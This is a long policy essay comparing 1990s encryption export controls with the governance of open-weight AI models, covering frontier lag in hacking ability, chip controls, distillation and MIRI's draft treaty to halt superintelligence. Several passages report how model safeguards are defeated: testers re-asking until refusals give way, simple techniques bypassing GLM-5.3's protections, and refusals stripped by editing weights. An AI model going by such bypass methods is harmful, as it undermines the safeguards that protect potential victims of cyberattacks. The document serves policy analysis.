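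In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who can intercept a connection changes the browser's opening request so that it asks for export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit key, the longest RSA key the old rules allowed. (Public keys must be much longer than the keys in the table above because there are faster ways to break them than trying every possibility.) Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the weak key even though they had not requested it. Once the attacker has broken the key, he can read or change the traffic.

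Breaking one of these keys cost about $100. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), a server usually kept the same weak key until it was restarted, so an attacker who broke the key once could use it against many visitors. Researchers showed that the attack worked on the NSA's public website. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of the secure web servers that browsers trusted accepted export-grade keys on the day of the announcement, and 6.5% did a week later.

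Logjam followed FREAK by two months and exploited export-grade versions of Diffie and Hellman's method. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself, the rules that browsers and servers follow to set up a secure connection, so it affected all modern browsers. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that most of the vulnerable servers relied on one of two 512-bit prime numbers. After a week of computing on each prime, they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. The flaw affected 8.4% of the million most popular websites.

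These percentages measure how many servers were open to attack, and nobody knows how many attacks took place. Careless programming and slow maintenance were also to blame, along with the export rules. Adrian (2016) nevertheless argues in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers drafted the 1996 version of the protocol. The rules only partly met Collingridge's recommendation that restrictions be easy to reverse. The government could repeal them with a new regulation, but the repeal did not remove the weak encryption from software that people had already installed.

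### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Strong encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* lists protecting companies from espionage, personal records from exposure and military secrets among its purposes. Criminals and hostile governments benefit too, and people can die when police or spies fail to read a message. But when controls on encryption fail, millions of other people also become safer, which is not true when controls on nerve gas fail. The National Research Council's committee recommended that the government promote wide use of encryption while preserving what it could for police and intelligence agencies. The United States could therefore give up most of its controls with tolerable harm. The case is good evidence that technology that can be copied for free is hard to contain, but it gives no reason to stop trying when the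 technology is far more dangerous.

Encryption software also had no physical chokepoint. The committee thought that governments could control encryption hardware about as well as other munitions, but a disk with an encryption program looks like any other disk, and the program can cross a border over a telephone line. (AI chips are similarly easier to control than AI models.) Once someone had posted a program online, officials could not undo the release, however quickly they noticed it.

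Other countries gave the United States little help in restricting encryption. The main producers all controlled exports to some extent, but American companies complained that US rules were stricter. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey of national policies, found that only a few countries had strong controls on the domestic use of encryption.

The closest thing to a chokepoint was the handful of American companies that made the software most of the world used. By regulating them, the government could decide how well an ordinary customer's messages were protected by default, but it had no such influence over people willing to install another program. Its influence over ordinary customers also depended on American companies keeping their lead, and the controls gave rivals such as Brokat a way to take business from them.

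## Open-weight AI models

An AI model, like an encryption program, is a file that anyone can copy once it is online. The file contains the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and sell access to the models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. The leading open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

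One programmer could write PGP, but training a leading AI model takes a company with thousands of scarce chips. Governments can therefore restrict the chips before a model is trained, but there is almost nothing they can control once the developer publishes the weights. How long a dangerous capability stays out of general reach depends on the frontier lag, which here means the time between the best closed model reaching a capability and the best open-weight model matching it.

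### Why nobody can recall a published model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen requests, ban users who misuse it, fix weaknesses as they are found, and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Users then run the model on their own machines, where nobody else sees what they do with it.

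Refusal training, in which the developer teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is one safeguard that remains after the weights are released. But the refusals are part of the weights, so a user who can change the weights can often remove them. AISI's testers seldom needed to do that. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they asked again a few times.

Z.ai tried to make GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, safer by adding systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told Baptista and Chen that such protections are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Anthropic's protected models. They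 work for Anthropic, a competitor, but government testers found much the same with other open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that the safeguards on Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, though it is unclear from the trials with laboratory novices how much such answers help a beginner.

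Downloading a model is easier than running it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open*, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), nearly seven times what the largest gaming graphics card of 2025 held. Anyone who lacks such a machine can rent one, but the rental company then has at least a customer record. Running a capable model also gets easier with time, because developers learn to fit the same ability into smaller models. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported in *Open-weight models* (August 2025) that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. A capability therefore spreads first to people who can pay for a server, and later to people who can run it at home without leaving a record.

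Running costs are falling too. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Evaluators usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by testing an open model, finding an earlier closed model that scored about as well, and counting the months between the two releases.

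AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months is a range across two kinds of test, not a statistical margin of error. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. In simulated attacks on company networks, including a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones" that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. In most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

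CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its May 2026 analysis found an average gap of 8 points since January, which Epoch equates to four months. Tech Jack Solutions gives a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points, or roughly three and a half to five and a half months if the same conversion rate applies.

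| Evaluator and date | What the tests measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months, from release dates |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months, from release dates |
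| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | Open models | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Evaluators disagree on whether open models are further behind in hacking or overall. CAISI estimates that the hacking lag is two months shorter than the overall lag, while Epoch AI estimates that it is two or three months longer. The trend is also unclear. AISI found that the hacking lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, but that change is well within the uncertainty. The best open models appear to have stayed between three and ten months behind since early 2025.

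These comparisons leave out any stronger models that companies have built but not released, so the lag behind the best existing model is probably longer. They also measure the lag on the day an open model comes out, and it then grows until the next open release because closed models keep improving.

### Why the lag depends on the task

Developers can quickly close a gap in a skill they choose to train. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to improve at finding security flaws. By Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cornelißen notes that it was well behind both at the next step of a cyberattack, turning a flaw into a working attack.

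A model that makes occasional mistakes can answer most single questions and still fail an operation with dozens of steps. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it finishes a 32-step attack about 52% of the time. At 94% per step, it finishes about 14% of the time. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research firm Irregular, found that Kimi K3 was limited less by lack of knowledge than by its unreliability in keeping a long operation going and adapting to setbacks. AISI is more cautious about its own network tests, since it cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or general persistence.

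The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can end up in training data. Closed developers have the same opportunity, so the longer lag on private tests suggests that makers of open models use it more, or that their models generalise less well to unfamiliar problems.

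An overall lag can therefore be misleading for a government deciding how long it has to prepare. The government needs to know the lag for the particular capability it fears, measured on tasks that resemble real use.

### What happened after Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). It was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a software flaw to attack a computer) without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to trusted organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first.

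If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent would appear between 7 August and 7 November. AISI warned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would make as large a jump. But in June one of its officials, Andrew Strait, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

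Kimi K3 arrived before the predicted period began, with its weights due by 27 July. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in its first tests and averaged 22 steps, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's results. Kimi K3 could therefore sometimes match the result that made headlines in April, but less reliably. It did worse at writing exploits. In 41 attempts on flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

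GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos Preview. Z.ai published its weights on 28 August, four months and three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. On the same exploit test, it scored 54% by Z.ai's figures, compared with 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The headline of an article on their findings was more modest: *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026).

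Other testers found a larger gap. Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months. Counting back from August, that makes GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. In October, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading models still did better, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

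The prediction was about right for writing exploits, where an open model came close near the early end of the range. For carrying out a whole attack, the evidence through the end of October does not show that any open model had matched Mythos Preview's reliability. Closed models had meanwhile improved, and by July the best one averaged 28.5 steps of "The Last Ones".

Defenders used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. They had more trouble repairing them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck, a security firm, had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had been reported to software maintainers. The ledger may be missing some fixes, but the gap is too large for missing entries alone to explain.

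The enforcement condition from the start of this subject applies here in a slightly different form. Nobody has to detect a violation, because the closed model's announcement is the warning, but the frontier lag has to be longer than the time needed to find a flaw, repair it and install the repair. For example, a flaw in hospital software might take two months to find, two to repair and four more for hospitals to install the update. With a ten-month lag, the upper end of AISI's 2025 figures, the hospitals would finish two months before attackers got the model. With a lag of under five months, they would not have finished installing the update by then.

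Repairs can even help attackers for a while. Open-source programmers often post a fix publicly before users receive the update that contains it, and the fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can shorten the delay by sending out updates sooner, but users and institutions decide when to install them.

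*Model Panic*, an article from the free-market think tank R Street, doubts that such restrictions control a capability at all and suggests they may only determine who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. The record supports a middle view. Anthropic kept a powerful hacking tool from most attackers for several months, much as officials had hoped to delay the spread of encryption. But how long the delay lasted depended on Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in the same month, April, so even then Anthropic was not the only company that had to be careful.

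### Chips and rented computing power

Developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is advanced AI chips, because few companies can make them and governments can count them, as inspectors count centrifuges.

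However, a follower needs far fewer chips than a leader. Epoch AI's database estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, from August 2025. The models score almost the same on Epoch AI's index, 148 and 150, with overlapping margins of error. By these estimates, Moonshot matched GPT-5 within six months with about one-eleventh of the computing. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, so the ratio could be quite different. But it makes sense that a follower would need less computing, because it can use methods that others have already found and published. Chip controls are therefore better at keeping a country from taking the lead than at keeping it from following.

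Chinese companies could also rent time on chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to data centres abroad entirely.

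Suppose Moonshot were the only maker of open models and each new model came out five months behind the frontier. If it released a model every six months, the best open model would be five to eleven months behind, or eight on average. If it released one every year, the range would be five to seventeen months, or eleven on average. The rule would then give defenders three more months on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. The gain would be smaller if Z.ai or DeepSeek filled the gaps, and larger if the shortage also made each model weaker. It is too early to see either effect, and no chip rule can affect the models people have already downloaded.

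### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also catch up by distillation, in which it sends a better model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can pass on skills that were expensive to develop, without anyone stealing the weights.

A White House memorandum of April 2026 called such campaigns unauthorised and said that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they look comparable on some benchmarks. In July the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's weak results in hacking fit the accusation. A distilled model might be weak at hacking because American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves fewer good answers to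 copy. The results would also fit other explanations, such as Moonshot choosing to focus on other skills.

Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that the memorandum's claim was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and cites the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example. GLM-5.3 strengthens his point. Whatever Z.ai copied, it also trained the model by letting it practise, and GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws than the American models Z.ai might have copied.

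Companies can make distillation harder by watching for accounts that send unusually many questions and by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. They cannot stop it completely while they sell public access to the model, because someone copying it can divide the questions among many accounts. Withholding a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is more effective but means giving up most of the revenue it could earn. Limits on distillation also matter less as open models improve, since anyone can train on the outputs of a downloaded model without its developer knowing.

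The US government has tried restricting access to closed models directly. According to Khawam, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The 1990s rules on encryption also affected Americans, because those who downloaded Netscape's browser received the version with weak encryption made for foreigners.

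### Who decides whether to publish

The remaining control is to stop a dangerous model from being published. So far this has depended mainly on the developers. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while it strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. This was unusual for a maker of open models, and Baptista and Chen quote one observer who took it as a sign that Chinese practice was becoming more sophisticated. But two weeks is much shorter than the months that repairs take, and competition gives every developer a reason to keep the delay short.

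*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a more systematic version, in which developers would decide how openly to release each model based on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A weak model might go online at once, while a model with dangerous abilities would go only to vetted researchers. Evaluators would have to judge a model by what users could do with it after removing its safeguards, because its behaviour at release would soon stop mattering.

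The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models does not yet cover open ones. Even a compulsory American rule would not bind Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, the companies that matter most, and stopping Americans from downloading their models from servers abroad would require much heavier control of the internet.

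China could do more to limit the spread of open-weight models. On 8 July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, and that the options included barring publication, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In October, Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models.

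If China adopted such controls, the gap between closed and open models could widen quickly, because so few companies elsewhere publish models of similar strength. Even if the aim were to keep a commercial or military advantage, the controls would make attackers in other countries wait longer. But the controls would be fragile, because one capable company in any country could undo them with a single release. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would remain available regardless.

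### The case for open weights

Many users of open models want protection from the kind of decision Anthropic had to make in June. A hospital or government that runs a model on its own computers keeps its data in-house, and no foreign official or company can change the model or switch it off. AISI lists both advantages. They matter most to countries without a leading AI company, which would otherwise depend on American or Chinese suppliers.

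Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. Z.ai argues that advanced tools should be available to small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software, not only to the few organisations that a closed developer selects. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because wide access to hacking tools helps organisations that can repair their software quickly, such as large technology companies, but endangers slower ones, such as hospitals.

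Researchers need weights to study how models work internally, and AISI's transparency team uses them for some of its safety research. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, compares open models with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. The comparison works well for innovation but less well for safety. A fix to open-source software protects everyone who installs it, but an attacker who has downloaded a dangerous model has no reason to switch to a safer version.

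Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models at home would hand leadership in them to other countries. Much of that leadership has already moved abroad. This strengthens the argument against a purely American ban, which would remove few of the most dangerous models from circulation and push American users who want an open model towards Chinese ones. It also weakens the argument, because lifting or avoiding American restrictions does little to reduce the danger. A rule on publication therefore needs China's agreement, much as a pause in influenza research needed laboratories outside the United States to take part.

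Anthropic says its concern about authoritarian states using AI for military superiority or repression does not depend on whether a model's weights are open. It says the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army. A ban on publishing weights would not affect such a model.

A last argument is that people who download a model still lack the computing power to advance the frontier. By a rough calculation from the figures above, a thousand chips of the type common in 2024, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need five and a half months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 and more than five years to repeat that of GPT-5. Individuals have far fewer chips than that, so the argument holds for most downloaders. It is much weaker for a well-funded company or a government, which could also save a great deal of computation by starting from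 published weights.

The argument also doesn't apply to misuse, since an attacker only has to run a model that someone else has trained. For hacking, the threshold is having the weights and a rented server, and people all over the world crossed it when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. But developers still need large numbers of chips to build the next, more capable model, which gives governments a chokepoint that the spread of open models has not yet removed.

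## Halting AI while training still needs large data centres

A developer cannot recall a published AI model, but anyone who wants to train a better one still needs thousands of specialised chips, which governments can find and count. Some researchers want governments to use this chokepoint now, before anyone trains a dangerous system. The fullest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty and a commentary on its articles.

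The threshold in the draft is an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until researchers know how to build such a system safely, which the authors think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and could veto its main decisions, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections.

### What the draft would restrict

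Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, so the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). It also limits how many chips anyone may connect without supervision. It counts chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and faster or slower chips count in proportion to their speed.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
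| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Any other training | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Connecting AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect few private individuals. Companies would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Governments would have 120 days to locate every larger cluster, using sales records, electricity use, informers and their intelligence agencies. Inspectors would then follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site.

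Under MIRI's draft agreement, an undeclared cluster above the limit would be a violation whatever its owner was doing with it, and anyone who trained above the limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to judge intentions, whereas inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention do. The 1946 plan for atomic energy had the same advantage, but it required an international authority to own the dangerous plants. MIRI's draft would leave data centres privately owned and rely on inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic.

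### Why the authors would not wait

Others would prefer to delay a pause until AI is closer to human level. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a government that waits may act too late. Chips also keep spreading to more owners. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state data centres probably did not exist in 2025, but expect governments to want such centres once they see how AI could increase their power.

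Their other reason is that inspectors would have more to watch if the halt came later. With the methods of 2025, chips training a model exchange far more data than chips running one, so slow cables between chips can make it impractical to train new models while still permitting the use of old ones. Once a dangerous model exists, people can do harm just by running it, and inspectors would need to know what they are asking it to do. If the model can also do AI research, running it could produce better training methods, which would weaken the limits on hardware.

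In August 2025 the authors thought that existing models were not obviously capable of this. But in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A government that adopted the draft now would probably have to police some uses of existing models from the start, which is the more intrusive monitoring the authors hoped to avoid.

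They also doubt that one country could halt AI alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

### How long a limit on chips would last

A limit on chips works only while dangerous training needs more of them than people can hide, and better training methods keep reducing the number needed. The time until a hidden cluster could do the job within one year is:

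years = log(compute needed today ÷ compute the cluster performs in a year) ÷ log(yearly reduction factor)

An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, but if they achieved 40% of that speed, sixteen H100s would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations to train today, which is 5,000 times as many. If better methods cut the requirement to a third every year, then after about 7.8 years the sixteen chips could train the system in a year. If the system would take only 10²⁵ operations today, they could do this after about 3.6 years.

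Both starting figures are assumptions. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, or whether current methods could produce it. Scher and colleagues assume a faster 8-bit format and 50% utilization, which favours a cheat. Under those assumptions, the same 16 chips would perform about 5 × 10²³ operations a year, and the two waits would shrink to 6.9 and 2.7 years.

A cheat might also hide more than 16 chips. The authors expect inspectors to find the largest data centres easily but struggle to find small ones. The table combines their judgements with the calculation above, assuming 40% utilization and a threefold yearly reduction.

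| Hidden H100s | Chance of discovery, in the authors' view | Wait if 10²⁷ FLOP is needed today | Wait if 10²⁵ FLOP is needed today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Permitted without monitoring | 7.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 100 | Finding anything smaller may be quite difficult | 6.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 4.0 years | None |
| 10,000 | Intelligence agencies can probably find it | 1.9 years | None |

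The agreement's safety would depend more on the smallest cluster that inspectors could reliably find than on the legal limit. If they missed clusters of 1,000 chips, the agreement would lose almost half of the 7.8 years.

The threefold rate is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues take it from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who looked at language models up to 2023 and gave a range from a little under twofold to about fivefold a year. With that range alone, the estimate of 7.8 years would become about 5 to 14 years. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the rate was about fourfold, which would give 6.1 years.

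Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reached a more reassuring result in November 2025, finding that most of the measured progress since 2012 came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. Improvements that also work at small scale gave less than a hundredfold gain in eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would take about 20 years of progress for 16 chips to be enough.

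The evidence from 2026 suggests faster progress, but it measures something slightly different. Moonshot matched GPT-5 within six months using an estimated one-eleventh of the computation, but it could learn from a leader's model. Under a halt there would be no new leading models to learn from, though copies of older ones would remain. METR's finding measures how fast models improve rather than how much computation they need, but it gives no reason to expect a slowdown. Threefold is a reasonable middle value, but a government relying on the agreement should plan for a faster rate.

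### Why the draft restricts research too

Lowering the legal limit from 16 chips to 8 would add less than eight months to any of these waits, because a threefold yearly improvement makes up for a halving in that time. Slowing the research would have a much larger effect. If the yearly improvement fell from threefold to 1.2-fold, the wait of 7.8 years would become about 47. The authors want a halt that could last for decades, and no limit on hardware could last that long while research continued freely. They warn that ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and governments would have to monitor them or give up.

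The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training a model across many small, scattered clusters, which would get around the 16-chip limit. Research on better AI chips would be covered too, because such chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars. The technical body would decide which restricted work to ban and which to allow under supervision.

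Verifying a ban on research would be much harder than counting chips, but Scher and colleagues reply that few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work, place auditors in some organisations, and offer money and asylum to informers. Inspectors at the permitted medium-sized training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest forbidden research. The draft cites an international centre, founded in 1994, that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

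These measures could probably slow a large, organised effort, but the authors concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers would be hard to detect. Earlier cases support that concern. The Soviet Union sent biologists to Asilomar while it was building a secret weapons programme, and Diffie and Hellman needed only mathematics to rediscover what GCHQ had kept secret. AI researchers are somewhat easier to obstruct than mathematicians, since they usually must test an idea on a large model to know whether it works. But 16 unmonitored chips are enough for many smaller experiments.

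A ban on AI research would restrict freedom considerably. Scientists would need permission to pursue or publish some ideas, and governments would watch people who had broken no law. American encryption controls led to a court fight over whether source code is protected speech, and the ban would raise the same question for far more people. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and want the ban to be as narrow as possible. They argue that the alternative threatens freedom more, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. That argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is possible and fairly close, because others would be weighing certain surveillance against a speculative concentration of power.

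### Why chips are a better chokepoint than centrifuges

Nearly any state can build a simple gas centrifuge, by Kemp's account, but nobody has found a comparably simple way to make advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues describe how few companies the industry depends on:

- Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips.
- TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips.
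- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
- Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need.

A country that wanted to avoid inspection would have to reproduce most of this supply chain. By one estimate, if governments dismantled the existing chips and factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough for superintelligence. The chokepoint is weakening because China is building its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips, but it is still much stronger than controls on centrifuge parts, which a determined state can make for itself.

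The draft is stricter about factory equipment than about chips because most chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce them for much longer. A country could join the agreement, build factories legally and then withdraw, a weakness North Korea exposed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both governments would therefore have to approve each transfer of this equipment, and they could also cap how many chips the world makes each year. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status. According to the paper, IAEA inspectors already work there through an agreement with the United States.

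Controlling chip production does not affect chips already sold. Even if inspectors found them all, a government could expel the inspectors and start training. At 40% utilization, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in under ten months, or in about four months under the paper's assumptions. A centre ten times as large would need a tenth of the time. Other governments would know on the first day, as with a seizure under the 1946 plan, so they would have almost the whole breakout time to respond, but that might be only weeks.

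Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips to lengthen the breakout time, but decided against it because the world would lose too much useful AI. They rely instead on concentrating chips in known places, where other countries could disable them if sanctions failed. Disabling them seems workable against a small country, but against the United States or China it would mean attacking a nuclear power, and the agreement depends on each of them believing that the other might do it.

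### Models that already exceed the limit

The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would have come too late for many existing models. By mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that, including DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and whose weights anyone can download. Scher and colleagues compare their limit with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap ships they already had. Scrapping a model is harder to verify than scrapping a battleship, because nobody can check that every copy of a file has been deleted.

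The proposal does not try to stop people from using published models, but it would limit further training of them to 10²³ FLOP so that they don't improve much. The 16-chip limit was chosen so that an unmonitored cluster would need about two years to reach the limit for new models. However, the same cluster could reach the lower limit for existing models in about ten weeks, or six months at 40% utilization. Further training can add dangerous skills, as it did when Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise hacking, though it is unclear how much computation that took. The technical body could close this gap by lowering the chip limit, but there would then be many more small clusters to find.

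The objection is stronger now than when MIRI published the draft, because the best downloadable models are more capable. The agreement still has a purpose, since none of these models is superintelligent and the draft is meant to stop the next several steps toward superintelligence. But if the agreement collapsed, people who resumed development would start much nearer the threshold than they would have a few years earlier.

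### Where to put the limit

Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore argue for a low limit on training, since one set too high could be fatal, while erring low would only rule out some useful AI. They would prefer to limit a model's abilities directly if anyone could predict them before training.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also favour limits on computation. To keep the limits up to date, they suggest that evaluators give models a broad set of tests and that regulators lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less computation than before. They add that such tests are still imprecise, so regulators would need a wide safety margin.

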